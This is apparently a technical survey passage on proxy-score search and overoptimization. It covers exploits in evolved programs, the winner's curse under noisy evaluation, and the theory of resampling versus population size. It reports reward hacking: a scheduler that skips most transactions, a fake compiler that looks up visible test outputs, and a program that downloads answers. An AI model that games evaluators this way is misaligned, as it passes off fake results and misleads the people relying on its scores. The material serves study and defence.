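The late fall happens because exploits are more common than honest programs that can beat them. An exploit turns up about once in 1,000 proposals, and an honest program that scores above 4 turns up about once in 32,000. A search of a few thousand candidates has usually found the exploit and nothing that beats it, so the exploit's chance of winning peaks at about 87% near *N* = 3,500. A search of 100,000 candidates averages about three honest programs above 4, and only 4% of such searches contain none.

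The exploit's chance of winning depends heavily on its score, *B*. With *B* = 3, about one honest proposal in 740 beats the exploit, and the exploit's chance of winning never exceeds about 20%. With *B* = 5, only one honest proposal in 3.5 million beats it, and the exploit still wins 97% of searches with 100,000 candidates.

A team with a large budget probably shouldn't count on the late fall in the chance that an exploit wins. That fall requires honest programs that can score above *B*, and many tasks don't allow that. In those tasks *q* = 0, so an exploit wins whenever one appears, and the chance of one appearing only grows with *N*. The cache-compression search of Poudel and colleagues was close to this case. An honest program that discards tokens can hardly do much better than an exploit that keeps them all, so extending the search was unlikely to displace the exploit.

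The late fall also depends on the exploit's score staying fixed, but exploits can improve. In transaction scheduling, one program raised its score a little by dropping about 45 transactions, and another raised it far more by dropping 297.

Pass rates differ because honest programs and exploits can tie at 100%. If the search keeps the first program to score 100%, and each proposal has probability *h* of being an honest program that does so, the program it keeps is an exploit with probability *p*/(*p* + *h*). With *p* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.004, that probability is 20%, and generating more candidates afterward does not change it.

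### Forty independent runs of 200 iterations

The most direct evidence about the number of candidates comes from Oved and colleagues at IBM, who ran each of three search strategies 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run. From the logs, they calculated the average best score for every number of runs *k* and iterations *t*, averaging over all possible choices of *k* runs out of the 40. This let them compare thousands of budgets without running new searches.

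On transaction scheduling, the evaluator's missing check dominated the result.

| Strategy | Average score of one run | Best score in 40 runs | Transactions the best program scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,255 | 4,386 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,229 | 4,973 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 4,766 | 21,277 | 3 of 300 |

Two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs ended with a program that skipped 297 of the 300 transactions. A team that had made only three of these runs, chosen at random, would have included at least one of those two with probability

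1 − (38 × 37 × 36)/(40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 15%

The chance of finding the exploit is 5% for a single run and 44% for ten runs. A small study of AdaEvolve would therefore probably have reported a legitimate scheduler, while a larger one would probably have reported the exploit, even with the same code and evaluator.

The exploit also distorts the single-run average, where AdaEvolve appears to lead. If both exploit runs scored 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

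The exploit probably distorts the advice on depth too. Oved and colleagues found that AdaEvolve did best on this task with 38 runs of 40 iterations, and they concluded that further iterations waste budget. But this setup can come so close to the maximum only if both runs that found the exploit had done so by iteration 40. In their later token paper, they confirm that the exploit appeared "early and cheaply". So the recommended 40 iterations probably reflect how soon the exploit turned up and are weak evidence of how long an honest scheduler keeps improving.

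The timing of the two discoveries is also evidence against a constant *p*. Both came in the first fifth of their runs, which would happen only once in 25 times if the discoveries were independent and every proposal had the same chance of being the exploit. Two events are weak evidence, but they suggest that some runs take an early direction that leads to the exploit and most do not. If so, doubling the number of runs would raise the chance of discovery more than doubling their length would, although both double *N*.

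An audit by Oved and colleagues found exploits on two other tasks. The PRISM evaluator accepted programs that answered only 2% of requests. Such programs won 22 of 120 runs, so three runs chosen at random would have about a 46% chance of including at least one run won this way. They excluded these programs by checking the success rate. Without that check, the best of 40 runs would have been an exploit for each of the three strategies.

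On Cloudcast, the simulator calculated a plan's price from data that the program itself submitted, and two of the 113 winners that the team could re-run had misstated the price. Running them again gave the same wrong price, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the error. One of the two was EvoX's top-scoring program. On this task, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with 40, and the false price may account for part of that rise.

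An advantage of independent runs over a single long run with the same total number of iterations is that an exploit found in one run cannot spread to the archives of the others. If an audit rejects the overall winner, the best programs from the other runs are still available. In 40 AdaEvolve runs, 38 of the winners did not use the extreme trick, whereas a single run of 8,000 iterations might have ended with an archive full of it.

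A team could also use its tokens to generate independent samples, which gives about six times as many candidates for the same number of tokens. With token use held equal and exploits removed, Oved and colleagues found that evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and strategy. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23–28%. AdaEvolve's apparent advantage on transaction scheduling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02 after the audit removed the exploit. However, the result depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution won by an average of 30% across the three systems tasks.

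### Longer searches in SpecBench

The transaction scheduler is one task with one gross flaw. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. A coding agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, then revises its program over many steps. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and held-out tests combine the same features. For example, a database that passed separate tests for joining and grouping tables must do both in one query. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

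Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which version to revise next:

- AIDE builds a tree of versions and extends the most promising one.
- Linear always revises the latest version and returns the final one.
- Autoresearch follows a single chain but keeps the version with the highest visible score.

No strategy had the smallest gap with every agent. With Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies. With Codex, AIDE had the best held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap, and the other two strategies did better on the held-out tests. The agents also used different language models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

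The results by search step are also mixed. The average gap across the middle half of runs stayed above zero throughout. It rose late in the search under AIDE and Linear but was flatter under Autoresearch. The 90th-percentile gap, which tracks the worst cases, remained high and often grew. More steps therefore did not reliably repair weak programs, though they did not make every search worse.

In one case, a longer search clearly made the result worse. An AIDE run on the C compiler task produced a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version compiled nothing and instead looked up the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. AIDE chose this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. In terms of the toy model, *B* was far above the honest scores that the search had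 reached, so one such discovery was enough to change which program AIDE chose.

Such deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from programs whose features worked individually but failed when combined. The gap can also widen without the true score falling, because the visible score may rise faster than the held-out score. The held-out tests are also harder by design, so an unfinished program can have a gap without exploiting the visible tests. The genuine compiler had a gap of ten points.

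Zhao and colleagues found a clearer trend in an earlier study, which they include as an appendix. Three language models optimized 43 GPU kernels. The proxy score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the real test was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. But the team counted any kernel that ran faster alone without speeding up training, whether or not it was an exploit. Some of these kernels may be legitimate improvements to a part that takes little of the total training time.

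Adding tests is an alternative to adding steps, but it did not always help either. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on an SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

### Best-of-*n* overoptimization curves

Much of the older evidence on the number of candidates comes from choosing among a language model's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then picked the best of *n* answers according to a small model and measured the large model's score. That score rose and later fell, following

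*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at *n* = 60,000. Sixty times as many answers raised *d* only from about 2.4 to 3.2, the same slow growth as the expected maximum.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a more pessimistic selection rule, results kept improving as the number of answers grew, so the fall depends on how the winner is chosen as well as on *n*.

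In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four ways the average true score can change as *n* grows: it can improve steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or decline immediately. They present a theorem that, for any bounded true score, this average changes direction at most once.

The toy model contradicts the theorem in that general form. Its winner's average true score starts at 0 with one candidate, reaches 2.3 with 100, drops to about 0.5 near 3,500 and recovers to 4.2 with 100,000. Cutting off extreme scores to make them bounded would not remove these two changes of direction. The theorem holds if the true score changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A single exploit in the middle of the proxy range breaks that condition, because programs that don't use the exploit have higher true scores on both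 sides of it. A team therefore cannot be sure that a rise or fall in its held-out score will continue in a larger search.

Khalaf and colleagues also show how to choose *n* using a calibration set, a sample of candidates with both proxy and true scores. Best-of-*n* weights each candidate in proportion to *u*^(*n*−1), where *u* is the candidate's proxy percentile written as a fraction. The weighted average of the true scores predicts the result for each *n*, and the team can pick the *n* with the highest average.

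The same idea works for logged program searches. Suppose a team has made 40 independent runs and measured the held-out score of each run's winner. It sorts the winners by proxy score, from lowest to highest. If no scores tie, the winner in position *j* is the best of *k* randomly chosen runs with probability

C(*j* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(40, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Multiplying each held-out score by this probability and adding the results gives the expected held-out score of a *k*-run search. If the expected score falls as *k* grows, the top-ranked winners are the programs to inspect. The method cannot reveal an exploit that none of the 40 runs found, so a team that plans 400 runs on the strength of 40 is extrapolating.

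## What noisy scoring does to the program that wins

So far, the toy model has assumed that the evaluator scores every program exactly. When scores are noisy, the winning program's score tends to overstate how good the program is, which is called the winner's curse. Noise also changes how often an exploit wins, and in some searches it makes exploits win less often.

### The winner's curse formula

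Suppose a search contains only honest programs, and that true scores and noise are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations *s* and *e*. Measured scores then have standard deviation σ = √(*s*² + *e*²). As in the regressional Goodhart effect, the share of a program's lead that is real is, on average, the share of the score variance that comes from true scores:

*h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

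The best of *N* programs measures σ*m*(*N*) above the mean, where *m*(*N*) is the expected maximum from the previous section. Its true lead averages *h*²σ*m*(*N*), and the rest is luck:

expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) σ *m*(*N*)

With *s* = *e* = 1, half of the variance in measured scores comes from real differences between programs, and σ is about 1.41. Among 100 programs, the one with the highest measured score is about 3.5 above the mean on that measure, but its true score is only about 1.8 above the mean. An exact evaluator would have picked a program with a true score about 2.5 above the mean.

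A larger search still returns a better program. The best of 10,000 programs has a measured score about 5.4 above the mean and a true score about 2.7 above it. Both the overstatement and the true score have grown by half. Gaussian noise alone therefore inflates the reported score and slows the search, but it doesn't make the winner worse on average as the search grows.

For pass-or-fail tests, the noise depends largely on the number of test items. When two programs answer the same *n* items, the noise in the difference between their scores is about √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is roughly the share of items on which they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items, the noise is 2.0 percentage points with 256 items but 7.9 points with 16, which makes a real difference of three points very hard to detect.

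The formula describes the winning program, whereas *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the winner's curse for the whole search procedure. It compares the winner's observed score with the average score on new data that a team would get by running the same search again and deploying whatever it returned. In the paper's experiments on tuned prompts, correcting for selection could change whether a tuned system was judged better than the default.

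### When most edits are harmful

The winner's curse formula compares the winner with the average candidate. In a loop that keeps editing one program, however, an edited version has to beat the current program, called the incumbent. If most edits are harmful, the best of several edits can be better than the average edit and still worse than the incumbent.

Suppose every edit lowers the true score by 2 points, and each comparison with the incumbent has independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The loop tries four edits per generation and keeps the one that measures best if it beats the incumbent. A single edit measures better than the incumbent when its noise exceeds half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. The probability that at least one of four does is 1 − 0.69⁴, or about 77%. The loop therefore loses about 1.5 points per generation on average, although every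 edit it accepts measures as an improvement.

More candidates make this loop worse, since it would lose only 0.6 points with one edit per generation. Sixteen times as many test items would cut the noise to 1 point and the loss with four edits to about 0.2 points. Hu and Tang prove the general version of this result for loops that draw new test items each generation and whose edits are all equally harmful.

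Their paper also shows how much acceptance inflates a score. For edits that each have a true effect of −*e*, the measurement error averages zero overall but 1.53*e* among those accepted. An accepted edit therefore appears, on average, to gain about half of *e* while actually losing *e*.

If edits differ in quality, some measured gains are worth accepting. Let true effects have mean μ and standard deviation *s*. With independent noise, the rule that does best over one generation accepts the top edit only if its measured gain exceeds

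−μ*e*² / *s*²

With μ = −2, *s* = 2 and *e* = 4, the threshold is 8 points. Accepting any positive gain is optimal only when edits neither help nor hurt on average.

Harmful edits seem to be common in practice. In some of their instruction-rewriting loops, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

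*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports the kind of decline the model predicts. The experiment edited the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using 40 problems for selection and 120 others as an audit. The models sampled their answers at random, and no large improvement was available. Keep-if-better loops accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of those edits brought no gain on the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points. The largest lost nothing, even though none of its accepted edits helped, so frequent false acceptances don't always do lasting damage. Each configuration had only three runs.

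ZayxShawn's remedy is a betting test that compares the edited program with the incumbent, using only problems that exactly one of them solves. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the edited program solves the problem, and halves when the incumbent does. The loop accepts the edit once the stake reaches 20, which limits the chance of accepting a given useless edit to 5% if the test's assumptions hold. Loops with this test accepted less than one edit per run on average. However, the edited program must solve at least eight more problems than the incumbent to pass, so a small test set will also block many real improvements.

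### Selection on 16 items and on 256

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in writing, then ran an experiment to test several of these predictions. In each of 20 generations, a Qwen2.5 model received its current instruction and four mistakes it had made, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best version replaced the current one if it scored higher on a selection set of *n* items, which stayed the same in every generation.

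The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories) and GSM8K. Each configuration had eight runs. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so *n* affected only the evaluation. The table gives results, in percentage points, for keep-if-better loops. The gap is the final score on the selection set minus accuracy on 600 held-out items.

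| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Gap, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Gap, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 256 items instead of 16, the gap fell to between 1 and 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings, and on Banking77 the p-value was just above the significance threshold (*p* = 0.058). This is the study's most reliable result, and it also held when a 14B model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model.

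The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected a larger selection set to produce better instructions, which happened on TREC but not on GSM8K. They also expected 16-item loops to reduce Banking77 accuracy, as had happened in their exploratory runs. Four of eight runs lost accuracy, but the average loss of 0.6 points was well within the noise. Selection scores in those runs rose by 12.5 points, so a team that looked only at its logs would have wrongly concluded that accuracy was improving.

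More careful acceptance rules did not help either. One used a threshold like the one above, with μ and *s* estimated from pilot runs. On 16 items it ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better, averaged over all settings. Another chose the best edit on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant, though the first rule was significantly worse on GSM8K and the second on 7B TREC.

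A conventional significance test reduced real gain more, by 7.4 points on TREC with the 1.5B model and 12.3 with the 7B model. With 16 items it accepted only three edits in 32 runs across all settings, so it blocked most of the good edits along with the bad ones. These results weaken the case for ZayxShawn's remedy on tasks where real improvements are still available.

A search that starts from a good program may be closer to most users' situation. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction that an earlier run had improved. With 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Four of the eight runs per configuration were added after the first results were known, so the statistical tests on the combined set are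 only exploratory.

### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also examined two established prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA evolves a pool of instructions by having a model reflect on failures, and returns the instruction with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions at the start and then searches among them.

After 1,000 evaluations with 16 validation items, GEPA's scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the scores showed a gain of 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, where the model already solved 95% of problems, the scores showed a gain of 6.2 points for a program that was 0.9 points worse. With 256 validation items, the measured and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

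The larger validation set made GEPA's reported scores more accurate but didn't make its programs detectably better. After 2,250 evaluations, the real gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256. The 16-item search used fewer evaluations to score each program, so it collected 91 programs while the 256-item search collected 9, which probably offset the extra noise. A search may therefore have chosen well even if the winning program's score is badly inflated.

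Scoring candidates on 256 items instead of 16 helped MIPROv2, which had almost the same set of instructions to choose from in both cases. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, and the 256-item run gained more in all five pairs. On Banking77, the 16-item scores showed a gain of 5 points, but the returned programs were on average 1.6 points worse than the starting program. Three of the ten 16-item runs returned the starting program because six to nine candidates had tied for the top score and MIPROv2 kept the first.

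The winner's curse formula predicts the direction of these errors better than their size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted value. The formula assumes an unselected pool of candidates, but GEPA had already used the validation items to decide which programs to develop.

### Lock-in of a lucky incumbent

Reusing test items has a second effect, which may protect a search from some bad edits. An edit's measured gain is the difference between two noisy scores, its own and the incumbent's. If luck added 10 points to the incumbent's score on the selection items and an edit doesn't get the same boost, the edit must be truly 10 points better to match that score. A lucky incumbent can then survive for many generations, a possibility that Hu and Tang call lock-in.

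Some of their results fit this explanation. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, scores overstated the gains from edits accepted in the first generation by an average of 9.1 points, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. No earlier decision had used the items at that point. For later edits that replaced an already selected incumbent, scores overstated the gains by 5.2 points, whereas the model predicted 9.7 for new items. Over the second half of the run, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 13.6 points, after adjusting for how easy the items were for the starting instruction. With 256 items, the inflation was 1.7 points.

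It is less clear whether lock-in blocks useful edits. In runs that tested every candidate on held-out items, about 14% of late candidates scored higher than the incumbent by less than 1.8 points, and the loop accepted almost none of them. But the held-out test has a measurement error of 1.8 points, so many of these improvements may not have been real.

Drawing new selection items each generation prevents luck from building up in this way, but it led to worse results in the one comparison Hu and Tang made. Three loops with new items accepted 33 edits and gained 14.4 points, while three loops with reused items accepted 16 and gained 21.3. This is probably because each new set of items gives a harmful edit another chance to score well. ZayxShawn's loops reused their problems but sampled the models' answers, and this extra randomness may be why lock-in did not protect them.

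*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) also supports this with a mathematical result. It studies an algorithm with one parent and one child per step. The task is LeadingOnes, which scores a string of *n* bits by the number of ones before the first zero. With probability *q*, the evaluator scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped.

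If the algorithm scores each parent once and stores the result, it needs at most about (1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)² steps on average when each mutation changes one bit, where *q* is the fraction of evaluations that are noisy. Even if half the evaluations are noisy, the bound is about 6*n*² steps. If the algorithm instead rescores the parent at every comparison, the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial unless the noise rate falls almost as fast as 1/*n*².

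Rescoring does so much damage here because one unlucky evaluation can undo a long run of progress. A parent with 90 leading ones scores only 10 if the noise flips its eleventh bit, and a far worse child can then replace it. A stored lucky score does less harm because it lasts only until a child's true score matches it. This assumes that mutations can produce real improvements as large as the lucky error, which Antipov and Doerr consider plausible for other standard problems too. The assumption is less plausible for a program search near its limit, where real improvements may be much smaller than the noise.

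### Luck in evolved pipelines and research agents

*Feedback Over Form*, a study of evolved code-writing pipelines, shows how much a single evaluation can overstate a winner's ability. The search scored each of 20 pipelines once per generation. The winner of one run solved 22 of its 25 search problems, or 88%, but averaged 57% on the full benchmark of 164 problems. Each generation used a different sample of problems, so a record score may reflect an easy sample as well as a lucky pipeline.

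Scores fell by 5–7% in relative terms, or 3 to 5 percentage points, when five-run averages replaced single runs. This is weaker evidence of a winner's curse because three of the four configurations were built by hand, so luck in the search cannot explain their losses. Those three lost 5.0 to 7.4 problems out of 164, compared with 7.8 for the evolved champion.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in an evolutionary search over machine-learning programs. The researchers ran the system on 30 past data-science competitions and measured where it would have placed on each leaderboard. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, the system was at the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. With fixed, hidden validation data and an external scorer, it rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th over the same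 period.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame lucky data splits, which let inferior programs survive. Their comparison also changed who did the scoring, so it does not isolate the effect of luck. To check whether the fixed data caused overfitting, they chose the final program using either the data from the search or data held out from it. The two choices performed almost equally well.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave Claude-based research agents validation sets of at least 5,000 items on most tasks and found little overfitting. The large validation sets probably explain much of the difference from Hu and Tang's 16-item loops. In one experiment the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, and they did at least as well as with full scores.

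This restriction also limits how much the search can exploit luck. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, the agent can have seen at most about 14 million different sequences of answers, so once the training data and random seeds are fixed, the final model is one of at most that many possibilities. A large error in any one of them is so unlikely that, with 95% confidence overall, the final model's measured accuracy on 5,000 items is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy. With 16 items, the margin is about 83 points, which is too wide to be useful.

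The results changed when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score at all costs. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

### Luck and exploits in the toy model

The toy model can separate the two effects. Suppose a population has 999 honest programs with *s* = 1 and one exploit that scores *B* = 4 before noise and has a true score of 0. Without noise, the exploit wins unless an honest program scores above 4, so the exploit's chance of winning is Φ(4)^999, or about 97%.

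With noise, the exploit's own score varies. It beats the honest programs at a measured score of *x* if all 999 of them fall below *x*. Averaging over the possible values of *x* gives its chance of winning:

∫ (1/*e*) φ((*x* − *B*)/*e*) Φ(*x*/√(*s*² + *e*²))^999 d*x*

| Noise, *e* | Exploit wins | Winner's average true score | Same, with no exploit in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 0.1 | 3.2 |
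| 0.5 | 73% | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Noise makes the exploit less likely to win because the exploit gets one noise draw, while the honest programs get 999. With *e* = 1, the highest-scoring honest program measures about 4.6 on average, above a typical exploit score of 4, and the search returns an honest program about 70% of the time. That program is mediocre compared with what an exact evaluator would find in a search without exploits, but it is much better than the exploit. At *e* = 2 the exploit rarely wins, but the evaluator ranks honest programs so poorly that the average winner is worse than at *e* = 1.

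This protection works only against an exploit with a modest score. With *B* = 8 and *e* = 1, the exploit wins more than 99% of the time. The scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions scored almost five times as much as the best complete schedule, so ordinary noise could not have hidden its advantage.

The protection also weakens when the search keeps finding the same exploit, since each copy gets its own noise draw. If each proposal again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the exploit, with *B* = 4 and *e* = 1, an exploit wins 25% of searches with 1,000 candidates, 53% with 10,000 and 71% with 100,000. Without noise, the figures were 61%, 73% and 4%.

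The largest search therefore goes from fairly safe to dangerous when its scores become noisy. It contains about 100 copies of the exploit, and the luckiest copy scores about 6.5 on average, compared with 6.2 for the best honest program. A team that relies on a large search budget to find honest programs that outscore an exploit also needs accurate scores.

Scoring the winner again reveals luck in its first score, but it can also make an exploit look more trustworthy. In the search with one exploit and *e* = 1, a winner that is not an exploit scores about 4.7 on average and falls to 2.3 when the evaluator scores it again. A winning exploit falls only from about 5.0 to 4.0, so anyone who takes a stable score as a sign of quality would trust the exploit more.

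Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran into this problem on a second benchmark, with the same fixed, hidden evaluation. Their system beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but a manual audit raised concerns about five of the winning solutions. One program, for a set of finance questions, had downloaded the answers and looked them up, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0 against a published best of 0.78. Its answers were right every time, so consistent scoring could not reveal the lookup.

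Averaging repeated scores can help an exploit win. In the toy search of 1,000 programs with *e* = 1, averaging 16 scorings of each program cuts the noise to 0.25 and raises the exploit's chance of winning from 30% to about 93%. Teams should therefore look for exploits and repair the evaluator before they start averaging repeated scores.

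## Dividing a fixed budget between repeats and a larger population

A team with a budget of 10,000 scorings could score 10,000 programs once each or 1,000 programs ten times each. Explicit averaging, or resampling, means scoring the same program several times and using the average. Implicit averaging means using a larger population and scoring each program once. Related programs have similar merit but separate errors, so the errors partly cancel when selection acts on many of them. Neither method removes an error that recurs at every scoring and passes from parent to child.

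### How runtime analysis measures robustness

Most of the theory on this choice comes from runtime analysis, which studies tasks simple enough for proofs. The runtime is the expected number of evaluations before an algorithm first produces the best candidate. The standard task is OneMax, where a candidate is a string of *n* bits and its score is the number of ones. Simple evolutionary algorithms need on the order of *n* log *n* evaluations without noise, and a robust one still needs about that many with noise. A superpolynomial runtime, which grows faster than every fixed power of *n*, counts as failure.

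Theorists name these algorithms by their numbers of parents and children. A (1+λ) algorithm makes λ children from one parent and replaces the parent with the best child only if that child scores at least as well. A (1,λ) algorithm always replaces the parent, even if the best child scores worse.

The (1+1) algorithm, with one parent and one child, tolerates very little noise. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) reviews earlier proofs that it can handle roughly one noisy evaluation in every *n*/log *n* steps. For 1,000 bits, that is about one in 145, ignoring constant factors. With much more noise, its runtime on OneMax becomes superpolynomial.

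### How many repeats a comparison needs

A hill climber that flips one random bit at a time shows why noise does so much damage. Suppose *i* of its *n* bits are ones, and each comparison between parent and child is correct with probability *a*. A flip helps with probability (*n* − *i*)/*n* and hurts with probability *i*/*n*, so the expected change per step is

*a*(*n* − *i*)/*n* − (1 − *a*)*i*/*n* = *a* − *i*/*n*

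The climber therefore makes progress only while its comparisons are right more often than its edits are harmful. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point and the climber scores parent and child *r* times each, its comparisons are right with probability *a* = Φ(√(*r*/2)). Scoring each once gives 76% accuracy, so the climber stalls when about 76% of the bits are ones. When 999 of 1,000 bits are ones, it must score each string 20 times to be more likely to improve than to get worse.

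Liu, Fairbank and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem*, calculated this climber's full runtime. With 10 bits, scoring each string once is best because the climber can find the optimum partly by wandering. It needs about 206 evaluations on average, compared with 612 if it scores each string ten times. The best number of repeats rises with string length. On 1,000 bits, runs with five or fewer repeats had not finished after 10 million evaluations, even when the climber kept a running average of its parent's scores.

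The same condition roughly applies to a program search that keeps editing one program, if good and bad edits change the score by similar amounts. In Hu and Tang's instruction-rewriting loops, only 4 to 39% of later rewrites were improvements. If a typical edit changes the true score by as much as the noise in one scoring, each program needs to be scored once in the 39% case and seven times in the 4% case. If the noise is twice the effect of an edit, the 4% case needs 25 scorings per program.

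Antipov and colleagues cite a proof that combining repeats by their median instead of their mean can require far fewer of them, on the order of log *n* if the noise is not too strong. This seems especially relevant to running times, where one slow run can distort the mean.

Repeats also estimate only the evaluator's average score, which may be wrong. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (Sudholt, 2018) describes a case in which extra repeats increase the runtime from polynomial to exponential. The noise in that case makes some strings near the optimum look better than the optimum, so averaging makes the search more likely to choose those strings over the optimum.

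### Why a few more children help

Producing several children per generation protects a search from noise without repeating evaluations. Antipov and colleagues studied an evaluator that scores a corrupted copy of each string, with *q* bits flipped on average. They proved that the (1+λ) and (1,λ) algorithms both have the same order of runtime on OneMax as they do without noise, even with *q* = 1, as long as λ is at least a constant times ln *n*.

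Part of the protection comes from children that are identical to their parent. When mutation flips one bit on average, about 37% of children are such copies, and the evaluator scores some of them correctly. With *q* = 1, the chance that every child appears worse than the parent is at most about 0.865^λ, which is 23% for 10 children and 0.07% for 50. Even the (1,λ) algorithm, which always discards the parent, therefore seldom moves to a worse solution.

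The rest arises because some of the winner's apparent gain is real. If mutation flips χ bits on average and noise flips *q*, about χ/(χ + *q*) of the apparent gain is real, or half when χ = *q*.

The populations needed in practice may be small. The proof's constant gives about 97 children for 1,024 bits at *q* = 1. But Ivanova, Antipov and Doerr (2023), in *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise*, got their best results for 1,024 bits with 5 to 10 children, at a lower but still constant noise rate.

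### Rescoring the parent

The algorithms in those proofs score the parent again in every generation. Sudholt recounts the history behind this practice. In an early study of simulated ants searching for the shortest path, random delays affected each trip. One lucky trip could make a poor path look good, and because the algorithm kept that score, the ants could take exponentially long to find the best path. Later researchers showed that re-evaluating the stored path in each iteration avoids this problem.

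This is compatible with Antipov and Doerr's LeadingOnes result, in which rescoring the parent made the search far slower. Their algorithm makes only one child per step. When a step makes many children, copies of the parent among them protect against losing it to one disastrous score. A program search near its limit may never beat a lucky stored score, so it should rescore its parents and compare averages.

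### Larger parent populations under strong noise

Keeping more parents helps less reliably than making more children. The (μ+1) algorithm keeps μ candidates, adds one child at a time and removes whichever candidate scores worst. Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Benefit of Sex in Noisy Evolutionary Search* that it fails on OneMax under strong Gaussian noise for any μ that grows polynomially with *n*. Under such noise, the algorithm removes even the best candidate at least half as often as it would if it chose at random, and mutation cannot replace such candidates fast enough.

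The theorem requires a noise variance of at least *n*³. For 100 bits, that means a standard deviation of at least 1,000 points, ten times the difference between the worst and best possible scores. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a program search whose noise is a few points.

The same paper shows that the compact genetic algorithm copes with noise. For each position, the algorithm stores the probability that the bit is a one, starting at one half, rather than keeping a population of strings. At each step it draws two strings from these probabilities and scores both. Wherever the two strings differ, it moves the stored probability by 1/*K* towards the winner's bit. With noise of ten points, it picks the worse of two strings one point apart about 47% of the time. The slight advantage that remains accumulates over thousands of small steps, and no string with a luckily high score is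 kept to mislead the search.

Stronger noise requires smaller steps, which means a larger *K*. *Efficient Noisy Optimisation with the Sliding Window Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2017) uses one formula that gives a *K* of about 1,500 for 100 bits and a noise variance of 1. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the compact algorithm needed about a tenth as many evaluations as a hill climber that resampled.

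A language model doesn't draw each bit of a program independently, so this result does not apply directly. The nearest equivalent is probably to judge an idea by the average score of all the programs that use it, rather than by their best score.

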